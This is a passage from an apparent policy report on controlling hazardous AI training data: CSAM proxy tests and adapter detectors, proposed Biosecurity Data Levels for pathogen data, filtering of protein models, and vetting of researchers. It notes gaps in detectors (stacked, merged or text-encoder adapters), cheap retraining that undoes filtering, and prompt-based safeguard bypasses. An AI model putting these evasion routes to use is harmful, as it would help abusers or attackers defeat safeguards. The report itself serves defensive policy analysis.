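Filtering made pictures of a child in glasses only slightly harder to produce. Someone using the filtered models needed at most 12 attempts for a 95% chance of getting one. The people in these pictures looked about 15 on average, instead of 7 or 8. This would matter to some offenders, but a 15-year-old is still a child. After a little further training on pictures of children, the filtered models took at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones.

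Cretu and colleagues also tested what a perfect filter would achieve, using a version of Stable Diffusion released before a particular Pokémon character existed. Its training data could not have included the character, and no prompt they tried produced it. After they trained the model further on pictures of the character, it drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. Perfect filtering might therefore stop people who can only type prompts, but it would not stop people who can download a model and retrain it.

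A larger experiment found a similar limit for other harmful content. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image model on collections in which 0% to 9.6% of the pictures were unsafe, a category that included violence, weapons, self-harm and sexual content. They tested each model mostly with prompts designed to produce unsafe pictures. With 9.6% unsafe training pictures, 26.4% of the outputs were unsafe. With none, 16.6% were still unsafe. When the team discarded every picture that any of four safety classifiers had flagged, the share of unsafe outputs fell only to 13.6%.

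Friedrich and colleagues attribute much of the remainder to the model's ability to combine harmless things. Their figures should not be applied to CSAM, which the study did not cover. A violent scene may need only a knife and a person, both common in innocent pictures, while CSAM requires a more specific combination.

A child in glasses is also much simpler than CSAM. Cretu and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy could not test body poses or pictures that hide the face. A model might also combine children and nudity less readily than children and glasses, or its developer might have trained it to refuse that combination while leaving it able to depict each subject separately. In either case, a proxy test would overstate the risk.

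A developer whose model can depict both children and adult nudity should therefore assume that a determined user could combine them, especially if people can download the weights. The developer cannot use the proxy to learn how often this would happen or whether a new safeguard has reduced it, because both require a direct test.

### Where the detectors do not reach

Both adapter detectors look for an adapter trained directly on abuse imagery. They could miss an offender who uses two lawful adapters together, one for children and one for pornography, because each might pass the test and the harmful combination would exist only on the offender's computer. Merging several adapters into one file causes a related problem, because the strongest adapter can hide the others. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave both cases outside their study, and Africa and colleagues did not test stacked adapters.

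Detection also depends on which part of the model an adapter changes. Some adapters alter only the text encoder, which interprets the prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Gaussian probing missed these entirely until the team also measured the text encoder. AISI's detector does not read the text encoder, so it may miss them too. Neither team tested adapters for video models.

Offenders will also adapt to any detector that platforms use. Gaussian probing withstood the one form of tampering its developers tried. AISI's method withstood several, but its developers found two others that were moderately effective and withheld the details. A platform that relies on either method will need to keep testing it against new forms of tampering.

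The largest gap is in testing unmodified base models. Both detectors learn from many labelled adapters for the same base model. There are far fewer base models than adapters, they differ in design, and nobody has a large set of them reliably labelled for whether they can produce CSAM. Kale and colleagues suggest examining a model's internals for the parts that combine children with sexual content, but they found no research that had used this approach to audit models for CSAM.

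## Which biological data should be restricted, and how?

US select agent rules do not cover genetic sequences, and much of the data about dangerous pathogens is free to download. The debate in biology is therefore whether governments should restrict a small part of this data before AI developers train on it. In February 2026, a group of scientists and legal scholars proposed a five-tier system for doing so. No government appears to have adopted it by early December.

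### Why a few kinds of data matter

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) describes three main kinds of data that AI developers use to train biological models. Sequence data gives the order of the building blocks in DNA or a protein. Structural data gives a protein's shape. Functional data records what a sequence or structure does, such as whether a genetic change makes a virus spread more easily or cause more severe disease.

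Biological models have to find patterns in data because nobody knows the rules of biology well enough to program them, as they can the rules of chess. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, learnt from about 150,000 known structures and can now predict hundreds of millions. Similarly, a model trained on enough viral sequences and their measured effects might predict what an untested genetic change would do. Those predictions could help vaccine designers prepare for new variants, but they could also help someone look for a more dangerous virus.

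Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of the scientists behind the proposal, said in *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that functional data is a useful point of control because producing it is expensive and requires a laboratory and expertise. She thinks restricting the models would be harder because biologists routinely share their models and build on each other's.

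### The five tiers

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, calls for restrictions on a narrow set of pathogen data. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out the details, sorting data into Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by what an AI model could learn from it. The levels are named after laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

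| Tier | What the data could teach a model | Who gets access | Main technical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi | Users with managed access | Activity logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape diagnostic tests | Users with an accredited identity | Physical security keys, hidden marks for tracing leaks |
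| BDL-3 | How viruses from families that infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Users with approval for a stated purpose | Secure research environment, decoy records |
| BDL-4 | What makes viruses from families with pandemic potential worse than known natural strains | Users who have passed screening | As for BDL-3, plus facial recognition |

Each tier adds its measures to those of the tier below. BDL-1 consists mainly of sequences and structures, while the higher tiers consist mostly of functional data.

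All four restricted tiers concern viruses, so data on even the most dangerous bacteria and toxins stays in BDL-0. Pannu focuses on viruses because a new pandemic virus could do far more harm than a toxin or a germ that does not spread between people. That priority is sensible, but it means some BDL-0 data can be harmful.

Pannu guesses that 99% of biological data would stay in BDL-0 and that BDL-3 and BDL-4 would affect a few dozen laboratories at most. She could not give a measured figure because nobody tracks these datasets. One large protein collection offers a rough check. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found that proteins from human-infecting viruses made up 0.11% of its entries, and that all viral proteins and their close relatives made up 4.8%. The share in BDL-1 would fall between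 these two figures, which is compatible with Pannu's guess. But the collection groups similar proteins together, so it understates how much raw data exists on heavily studied viruses.

### Three datasets sorted

Suppose a laboratory sequences a virus that infects only soil bacteria. Bacteria are not eukaryotes, so the sequence belongs in BDL-0 and the laboratory can post it online for anyone to download.

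A second laboratory sequences a virus that discolours tomato leaves. Tomatoes are eukaryotes, so this sequence would go into BDL-1, although the virus is unrelated to human disease. Other plant scientists would need an account to download it, and the database would log what they did. The burden on each user would be small, but it would fall on many people whose work poses no obvious risk.

A third laboratory checks whether a routine veterinary test still detects new variants of a poultry virus. If the virus belongs to a family that could cause an animal pandemic, the results fit BDL-2, because a model could learn from them which variants escape detection. The laboratory's purpose is entirely defensive, but other vets, who most need the results, could get them only after proving their identity and obtaining a security key.

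Classifying these datasets would require considerable knowledge of virus families, and the current definitions are open to dispute because they cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain properties. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older US research rules for using the same phrase, which left scientists to interpret it themselves. They regard their tiers as a first draft and want a later version to name the virus families, kinds of data and amounts that each tier covers.

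### How the controls would work

Researchers would work with BDL-3 and BDL-4 data in a secure research environment like OpenSAFELY. Before releasing results, staff would check them for dangerous sequences and laboratory instructions as well as private information.

Trained models are harder to check than tables of results, and their weights contain any dangerous abilities they have learnt. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore keep the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data inside the computing environment where researchers train them. That environment would also need enough processors to train large models, which existing health-data systems were not built to provide.

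The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) already has a similar rule to protect privacy. Its *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) prohibits researchers from sharing generative models trained on human genomic data from NIH controlled-access databases.

Several of the proposed technical measures are not ready. A hidden mark in a dataset could help officials trace a leak, but it has to survive editing without damaging the data. Decoy records can reveal an intruder, but an honest scientist might use one by mistake. Bloomfield and colleagues say that letting researchers analyse data without seeing it is an unsolved problem and may be impossible. An early version of the system would have to rely mostly on approvals, logs and locked computers.

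### Who would classify the data

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The process would have four steps:

1. The Board publishes classification rules and revises them regularly.
2. The scientist in charge of a project classifies its data before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool from the Board.
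3. An institutional or regional committee reviews the decision by a guaranteed deadline. The Board or its delegates review the most worrying types of experiment.
4. A scientist or committee that disagrees with a ruling can appeal to an independent body.

The deadline and the right of appeal are responses to problems at NIH, whose committees decide who may use human genetic data. Scientists have waited months for decisions, complained that some were arbitrary, and found it difficult or impossible to appeal. The proposal does not say how long a committee would have to decide, and a six-month deadline would not fix the delays.

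Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, at Harvard's Belfer Center, think more highly of the NIH system. They recommend extending the tiered access used for its Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes to more of the biological data that developers use for AI, and creating a central office to set common standards. Bloomfield and colleagues would accept NIH rules as a temporary measure, but they object that the agency funds much of the research it would be judging and that its rules often apply only to the scientists it funds.

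NIH could act sooner than Congress by attaching conditions to its grants. But those conditions would not cover privately funded laboratories, and Pannu says outsiders know least about what those laboratories produce. A law that covers everyone is therefore better in the long term.

### Why the proposal covers new data

Governments, like LAION, cannot recall data that people have already downloaded. Jaime Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, thinks trying to remove public data would probably be futile and could harm research and public health systems that rely on it. She adds that most of the data needed for future biological models does not exist yet, so controls on new datasets could still help.

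Her argument is strongest for functional data, because automated laboratories could soon measure far more viral variants than researchers have tested, and a government could set rules before those results appear. Her argument is weaker for BDL-1, because requiring a login for new viral sequences does little when anonymous users can already get so many old ones from the main public databases.

### What developers have left out of training

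Some developers already withhold viral data from their models. EvolutionaryScale removed many viral proteins from the training data of the open version of ESM3, its protein-design model. The training data of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. Pannu, who worked on Evo 2, said its performance on the relevant viral tasks was then "effectively random".

ESM3 provides the clearer evidence because its developers could compare the filtered model with an unfiltered one. Evo 2 had no unfiltered version, so nobody knows how well it would have done without filtering. Both teams also had no official guidance on what to exclude. Pannu told Axios that developers were making "their best guess" (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*).

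Maiwald and colleagues, from Britain's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere, tested filtering more systematically. They trained protein models of five sizes, with and without viral data. One test compared each model's ranking of mutations with the ranking from laboratory measurements. A score of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Between the smallest and the largest model, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. The filtered models therefore gained about 36% as much from being larger (0.071 ÷ 0.196, with an uncertainty range of 13% to 60%). On other proteins they gained 99% as much, so filtering limited the models' ability with viruses while barely affecting their performance on other proteins.

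One family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, and the models lost almost nothing on some others. The tests also measured how well a model predicts the properties of viral proteins, not how much it would help someone cause harm.

Maiwald and colleagues restored nearly all the performance lost to filtering by training the filtered models on the excluded data. Even for the largest model, this cost less than $80 in computing time. That figure leaves out the work of finding and preparing the data, but most of the relevant protein data is public. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) similarly found that retraining could undo the filtering of Evo 2's training data.

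A developer who releases a model trained on filtered data cannot rely on filtering alone if the removed data is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary. They withheld their own models, filtered datasets and retraining code.

Their results give some support to narrow data controls. Removing all viral proteins and their relatives took out 42 times as many entries as removing only those from human-infecting viruses, but in one of the larger models it increased the loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times. Filtering also mostly affected the virus families the team removed, so a model did not easily make up for missing data on one family by learning from others. Two of the team's members also helped write the BDL companion paper, and no independent group has repeated the work yet.

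### Can anyone identify the risky data?

The National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body, doubt that anyone can identify the dangerous data in advance (*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, 2025). It is hard to tell which features of the training data lead a neural network to a particular prediction. Developers therefore cannot remove only the data that would help a model make a virus more harmful and keep the data that would help it confirm that a vaccine is safe. They would have to exclude large amounts of data, and the National Academies expect this would hinder research.

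Supporters of the BDL system can reply that it sorts data by type, so nobody has to judge each data point. It also restricts access without banning training, so an approved vaccine laboratory could still build a model on BDL-4 data. The experiments on protein models suggest that excluding even a broad range of data need not worsen a model's performance on non-viral proteins.

This answers only part of the objection. Excluding viral data made the models worse at viral tasks in general, including those vaccine designers need. Maiwald and colleagues found no way to remove only the harmful uses. Approved access would help those designers, but anyone without it would have a weaker model.

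The tiers may also restrict the wrong data. They are based on the assumption that a model gets its most worrying abilities from functional data. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone, and that their system would need revision if models can generalise well from such data. Maiwald and colleagues found that a filtered model recovered part of its lost ability with viruses after training on measurements of non-viral proteins, which would stay in BDL-0. Before making the higher tiers compulsory, a government should therefore pay for experiments that remove one type of data at a time and measure which abilities the model loses.

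### Would controls have slowed the response to COVID-19?

Scientists openly shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories worldwide were studying how the virus enters human cells, and companies were using the results to design vaccines. A University of Virginia researcher who admires the BDL proposal points out in the blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) that much of this work could have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

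The *Science* paper recommends lifting restrictions on relevant data during an outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew the COVID-19 outbreak would become a pandemic, so an expert panel would have had to decide on an exemption with little evidence, possibly before it had held its first meeting. The blog post's author fears that even a short delay could have held back vaccines and diagnostic tests.

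The genome would probably have caused little trouble, since a plain viral sequence belongs in BDL-1 and a scientist could have downloaded it after logging in. The functional studies are the harder case, because laboratories could have carried on with their own experiments but would have needed approval to use one another's results.

An exemption would also have to cover older data on related viruses. Pannu told The Cognitive Revolution that vaccine designers knew which protein to target because of earlier research on the virus behind the first SARS outbreak. If that research had been in a restricted tier, an exemption only for data about the new virus would not have released it.

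A government could reduce the delay by making the exemption automatic. For example, restrictions on a virus and its close relatives could end when health authorities report an outbreak of a new disease, and resume only if the Board votes for it. Some dangerous data would then become public in outbreaks that turn out to be small, and nobody could withdraw it. That seems easier to accept than waiting for a committee to meet while a new virus spreads, but the proposal's supporters have not yet shown how they would weigh these harms.

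### Laboratories in poorer countries

Many outbreaks begin in poorer countries, where local scientists collect samples and share the sequences. Richer institutions then use the data to develop tests and treatments, which they may patent. *Equity in pathogen genomic surveillance*, an article in *Science*, warns that countries that get little in return may share less, as Indonesia did in 2006.

Access controls could make the bargain worse. A small laboratory might have to send its data to a secure system abroad and then struggle to meet the conditions for using it. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform, run partly on user fees, so that small laboratories can comply. Their companion paper has no comparable plan for laboratories overseas, and fees would burden those laboratories most.

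The direct burden of classification would probably fall mostly on American laboratories. They generate most of the high-tier data, according to the notes for *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, a podcast with Pannu and Bloomfield. But the system needs other countries' cooperation, because a laboratory anywhere can post a dataset for the whole world. Free access for qualified scientists in the countries that supply samples would be fairer and would give those countries a reason to take part.

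### What governments had done by December 2026

The United States still had no federal framework for judging the risks of biological training data in August 2026, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues. In January 2025, however, the Commerce Department had restricted exports of some advanced laboratory equipment, partly to limit the data that rival countries could produce with it. In June 2026, members of both chambers of Congress introduced legislation to designate biological data a strategic national resource.

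Much of the American interest is in making biological data easier to use. In *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress set up, says it wants a single entry point to high-quality data for researchers, called the Web of Biological Data. In May 2026 Judd noted that no legislation had created it. He wants any such system to have access tiers from the start, because putting federal data in one collection would give thieves a single target.

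NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) summarises a policy on dangerous research that the US government released on 28 July. The policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning certain experiments that make a pathogen more harmful, and adds reviews and reporting requirements for other work. It replaces the previous federal policy on research open to misuse, according to UCSF's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The funding ban could reduce the amount of BDL-4 data that laboratories produce, but deciding who may use that data is a separate matter.

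NIH also proposed a new policy on controlled-access data in December 2025. COSSA's *NIH Requests Public Input on New Human Data Protection Policies* shows that the policy deals with the privacy of research participants' data, such as genomes, health records and facial images. It would not change how pathogen data is handled.

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, with up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments, to use AI against biological threats (Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026)). The lab will need good pathogen data and may generate a lot of it, so Britain could soon have to decide which of its own results to share.

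## Who should be given access, and how are they vetted?

Access tiers work only if somebody can tell a vaccine designer from a person posing as one. Organisations that release sensitive data check up to four things: who the applicant is, where she works, what she wants to do with the data and, after approval, what she does with it.

Each check catches a different problem. An identity check stops applicants from using false names and makes them easier to find later, but it doesn't show whether they are dangerous. An institution check means an employer can vouch for the applicant and discipline her, but it excludes people with no suitable employer. A purpose check can reveal that an applicant needs less data than she asked for, though it depends heavily on what she writes. Monitoring is the only check on behaviour, and it works only while the custodian keeps control of the data.

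Vetting does not replace the legal exemption that anyone holding CSAM needs, such as the one planned for Britain's authorised testers.

### Health records and official statistics

All of Us is a US government programme that collects health records, genomes and survey answers from volunteers. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as a precedent for their tiers of pathogen data. The programme's *Data Access Framework* has three tiers. Anyone can see the public tier, which contains only summary statistics. The registered tier has data on individuals that poses a low privacy risk, and the controlled tier has more detailed data, such as genomes.

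Researchers who want to use either restricted tier must prove their identity to a federal standard, take privacy training every year and sign a code of conduct. They then receive a "data passport", so they do not need approval for each project. They must describe every project in plain language, and the programme publishes the description. Anyone, including the volunteers, can ask a review board to examine a project that might stigmatise a group.

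She works in a secure research environment and needs permission to publish statistics on fewer than 20 people. She also agrees in advance that the programme may publish her name if the board finds that she broke the code.

The researcher's institution must also sign an agreement. According to ORAU, an American research consortium, access starts within a week of a contracting officer approving the agreement. Getting the institution to sign may take much longer. Under the framework, community scientists with no institution were to be admitted after a trial period, but the All of Us Research Program states on its website that only researchers whose institutions have signed may have access.

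British statisticians use an approach called the Five Safes, which the Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s. A custodian considers five things before granting access:

- safe projects: whether the research is a proper use of the data;
- safe people: whether the researchers have the skill and honesty to handle it;
- safe settings: whether the computing system prevents copying;
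- safe data: whether the records still identify anyone;
- safe outputs: whether the results give away private information.

The last three limit the damage that a badly chosen researcher could do, but they are harder to apply to some AI safety data. A statistician can remove names from tax records and still study incomes, but removing the abuse from an abuse image makes it useless for training a detector.

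The UK Statistics Authority accredits researchers who want to use de-identified government data under the Digital Economy Act 2017. Applicants need a degree with substantial statistics or about three years of relevant experience, and must take a training course and pass a test. Successful applicants are listed on a public register for five years. A panel approves each project separately. Unlawfully disclosing personal information can lead to up to two years in prison, which is a stronger deterrent than losing an account.

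### Platform data under Article 40

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to unpublished data from very large online services, if they are studying a systemic risk such as the spread of illegal content. This now includes ChatGPT, which the European Commission added to the list of covered services in August 2026, as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

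A national regulator decides who qualifies, so a company cannot simply turn away its critics. For most services the regulator is Coimisiún na Meán, because their EU headquarters are in Ireland. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages EU researchers to apply through the regulator in their own country, which makes an initial assessment and sends it to Coimisiún na Meán.

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), who worked at Dutch universities, describe how they were refused TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two members of their three-person team had taken part in a pilot that discussed how Article 40 should work. The team applied on the day the portal opened, 28 October 2025, and was refused on 19 February 2026, about 80 working days later.

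Goanta and Iamnitchi had failed five of the seven criteria. They could not prove that they were researchers because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. They had also given too little detail on their independence from commercial interests, their security, their need for the data, and how they would publish results without exposing personal information. They now advise applicants to treat the application as a legal procedure and involve the university's lawyers and security staff from the start. They accept that such sensitive data justifies a high burden of proof.

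Regulators had received 49 applications for data access under the EU's Digital Services Act by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social-science institute, said in a conference talk in September that regulators had not approved any. Many applications were still under review, so these figures do not give a refusal rate.

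Approval does not guarantee quick access either. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the law firm Matheson, describes a process that can include requests by the platform to change the terms, and mediation. Researchers can also lose access at any time if they break the conditions. The Commission has enforced the separate right to public data by fining X 120 million euros, partly for denying researchers that data, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Years On*.

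### Click-through gating

Sites that host datasets and models offer a much lighter check. On Hugging Face, the owner of a dataset can require visitors to log in, share their username and email address, and accept conditions before they download it. The owner can review each request or let the site approve everyone automatically.

Gating tells honest users the rules, but a dishonest user may need only a false name and a free email account to get access. Once she has downloaded the files, the owner cannot see what she does with them. Gating is therefore better suited to data that is awkward to publish openly than to data that could help someone cause serious harm.

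| Scheme | Identity | Institution | Purpose | Conduct after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Us | Verified to a federal standard | Must sign an agreement | Researcher publishes a description; no routine prior approval | Logs, limits on exports, review board |
| UK accredited researchers | Named on a public register | Training and experience count as well | A panel approves each project | Secure system, checked outputs, criminal penalties |
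| Article 40 | Documents for the regulator | Research organisation; no commercial interests | Must concern a systemic risk in the EU | Regulator can withdraw access |
| Click-through gating | Usually an account and email address | Self-declared, if the owner asks | Self-declared, if the owner asks | Almost none after download |

### NTI's framework for biological AI tools

Most developers of biological AI tools have no scheme for managing access. Carter and Butchello (2026) propose one in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). They sort tools into four risk levels. The checks on a user depend on the tool's risk level and on whether the user downloads the full model or sends requests through an application programming interface (API) to a copy that the developer runs.

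| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General protein or genome model without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
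| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new laboratory data | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

Above level 1, using the API requires the same checks as downloading a model one level lower. The developer can relax the checks for API users because it can log their requests, flag unusual patterns and block a suspicious design, whereas anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards. An API can also help scientists who lack the computers or programming skills to run the model themselves.

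Developers rate the risk of their own tools. They consider what a malicious user could do with a tool, and rate it as riskier if it was trained on new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature or works across many organisms. Carter and Butchello admit that many developers lack the expertise for a full assessment. Two developers could therefore rate similar tools differently, and an applicant refused by one could go to the other.

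Suppose a vaccine researcher at a two-year-old institute in Ghana wants to use a level 4 model to predict whether a vaccine will work against new strains of a virus. She first asks for access through the API:

1. Software checks her email address or phone number.
2. Staff confirm that she belongs to an institution with a legitimate interest in the tool. They have not heard of the institute, so they look for a website.
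3. They verify her identity in a video call or from a government document.
4. They look for publications, conference talks or other evidence that she is part of the scientific community.
5. She explains why she needs the tool and completes training on misuse, if a course exists.

The developer can now let the applicant send requests to the model, and can watch for any that do not fit her explanation. If she later needs to download the model, staff also ask for evidence of the project, such as a grant document, and may contact a colleague who knows her plans. She signs a licence that forbids her to pass the model on, but after the download the developer relies mostly on her honesty.

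The researcher could easily fail at step 2 or step 4, because her institute is new and she may have published little. Carter and Butchello would let staff accept a reasonable explanation instead, and one of the experts they interviewed wanted a person, not software, to make these decisions. But the framework sets no deadline and gives her no right of appeal, so a busy reviewer could leave her waiting.

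The checks are lighter than some that scientists already accept. Companies that sell synthetic DNA often want a biosafety officer's signature before they fill a high-risk order. Lighter checks are reasonable for a software tool because it supplies a design rather than the physical material.

The bigger obstacle may be persuading developers to take part. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, a blog post by a University of Virginia academic, notes that universities promote scientists for releasing code and models openly, and that few promotion committees would value a restricted release as highly. The academic also worries about the cost of running a managed service for years. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for computing and shared platforms, which would help with the cost but not promotion.

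### How AI companies vet users

Companies with the most capable general models have started to vet users themselves. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its help with risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Vetting therefore determines who may use Mythos, which has fewer restrictions.

Organisations apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through one of two programs, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*: the Life Sciences Verification Program for life scientists and the Cyber Verification Program for security teams. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published in October, tells security teams to choose the access tier that suits their work and apply online.

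*Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, describes the program's three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks, and individual researchers may apply. Red Team Access covers attempts to break into systems with the owner's permission, and only organisations may apply. Higher tiers have fewer blocks and stricter checks on identity and security. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.2 as available to "vetted organizations", so it is unclear whether an individual with Defense Access could use it.

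Anthropic also monitors approved users. It keeps Mythos prompts and responses for 30 days by default, although some existing customers are exempt. By 15 December 2026, Defense Access users must switch to phishing-resistant login methods and stop using API keys. An API key is a string of characters that works for anyone who steals it, so this rule protects against outsiders using an approved user's access.

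OpenAI has similar schemes for biology. OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* requires applicants to show their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on behalf of their organisation. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls.

These schemes grew quickly. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic increased the number of groups with Mythos access to about 200 in June 2026 but declined to name the new ones. Neither company appears to publish refusal rates. Without those figures or a full list of users, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies choose fairly.

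Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the companies as a new centre of power because they help decide which defenders get the best tools. Governments can override their decisions. Anthropic had to suspend access to Mythos 5 because of US export controls, and restored it for a set of American organisations after the US government approved. An overseas user who passes every check can still lose access for political reasons.

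### Protecting people who test public models

People who test a public chatbot already have access to it, but they may lose their accounts or face a lawsuit because the usual terms of service forbid attempts to bypass safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed two promises that companies could make to researchers.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue anyone for good-faith research that follows its rules for reporting flaws. The promise would cover claims for breaking the terms of service and claims under two American laws: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes unauthorised access to computers, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans bypassing technical measures that protect copyrighted work.

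Under the technical safe harbour, the company would promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and to restore any that it suspended wrongly. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was documenting what the artist called its "visual plagiarism problem", which soon cost the artist hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions. Longpre and colleagues gathered much of their other evidence in informal conversations with people who had chosen to do such research, so that evidence does not show how common suspensions are or how many people never started such research.

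The researcher would also have to report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and avoid harming users or looking at their private data. Legal protection would depend on whether she had followed these rules, not on who she was, which is fairer to people without a well-known employer. This approach suits models that the public can already use, but not a store of dangerous data, because the data could already have leaked by the time anyone judged her conduct.

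In 2024 Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for security research but reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues wanted to end that discretion because a company could use it against a researcher who embarrassed it. OpenAI read an early draft of their proposal and extended its own safe harbour to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, although the scope remained unclear. Since then, no major developer appears to have adopted both promises in full.

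Researchers also asked the US government for an exemption from section 1201. It refused in 2024 because the Copyright Office found that three common methods do not by themselves break section 1201: using prompts to bypass a model's safeguards, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on the number of requests. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which favours stronger protection for researchers, explains that other methods could still break the law, such as bypassing encryption for research that is not about security. The decision also did not change researchers' risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

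Neither the decision nor a company's promise protects against criminal charges, so Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments consider separate protection for testing that may generate illegal content.

### Whom vetting excludes

Checks on an applicant's institution are the least fair part of most schemes because they favour people at established universities and companies over independent researchers who may be just as careful. Mark Russo, the only user known to have reported the abuse images in NudeNet, was an app developer with no laboratory affiliation. Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that common tests of legitimacy also disadvantage newer and poorer institutions, especially in the Global South.

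A custodian could reduce this bias by accepting other evidence, such as a reference from a known researcher or supervised work on a less sensitive dataset. All of Us already lets people without standard identity documents petition for access. Free access would also help, but someone would have to pay for the checks.

A company's critics are at a disadvantage when the company decides who gets access. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI improves the chance of admission to its programmes, and that some applicants never hear back. A company can exclude a critic by not replying. Anthropic tells applicants to its AI for Science programme, which gives researchers free credits, that it cannot reply individually to those it turns down.

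Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities, non-profits or a public body approve researchers, instead of leaving the decision to companies. Each partner organisation would have its own access keys and be responsible for misuse by the people it approved. The University of Michigan has already acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's user data. But a company could choose only a few friendly partners, so somebody else should help select them. Companies that won't give up the decision could at least publish their criteria, explain refusals and let an independent reviewer hear appeals.

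Article 40 shows that good vetting takes more than an independent decision-maker. The regulator has no commercial reason to protect TikTok, yet it refused experienced researchers partly over paperwork, and most of the work falls on one country's staff. A deadline, a chance to supply missing documents and enough reviewers would matter as much as independence.

### Impostors and insiders

Vetting can also admit the wrong person. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users through a personality quiz and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook had accepted his app, which he presented as academic research. His name and university post were genuine, so checking them would not have stopped him.

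A purpose check might have helped if somebody had compared his plans with what he later did. All of Us makes this easier by publishing project descriptions, because outsiders can notice a project that looks wrong. But one of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear their research interests will lead to funding cuts or intimidation. People who work with CSAM could have similar worries about offenders. A custodian could give their names to an independent auditor and publish only the number and types of projects.

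A custodian that approves an organisation may know little about the individual employees who use the access. It should therefore approve each user by name and cancel their access when they change jobs. For the most dangerous material, it should also require two-person access and a secure research environment, in case an approved user is dishonest.

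## How can others check a result when the data cannot be released?

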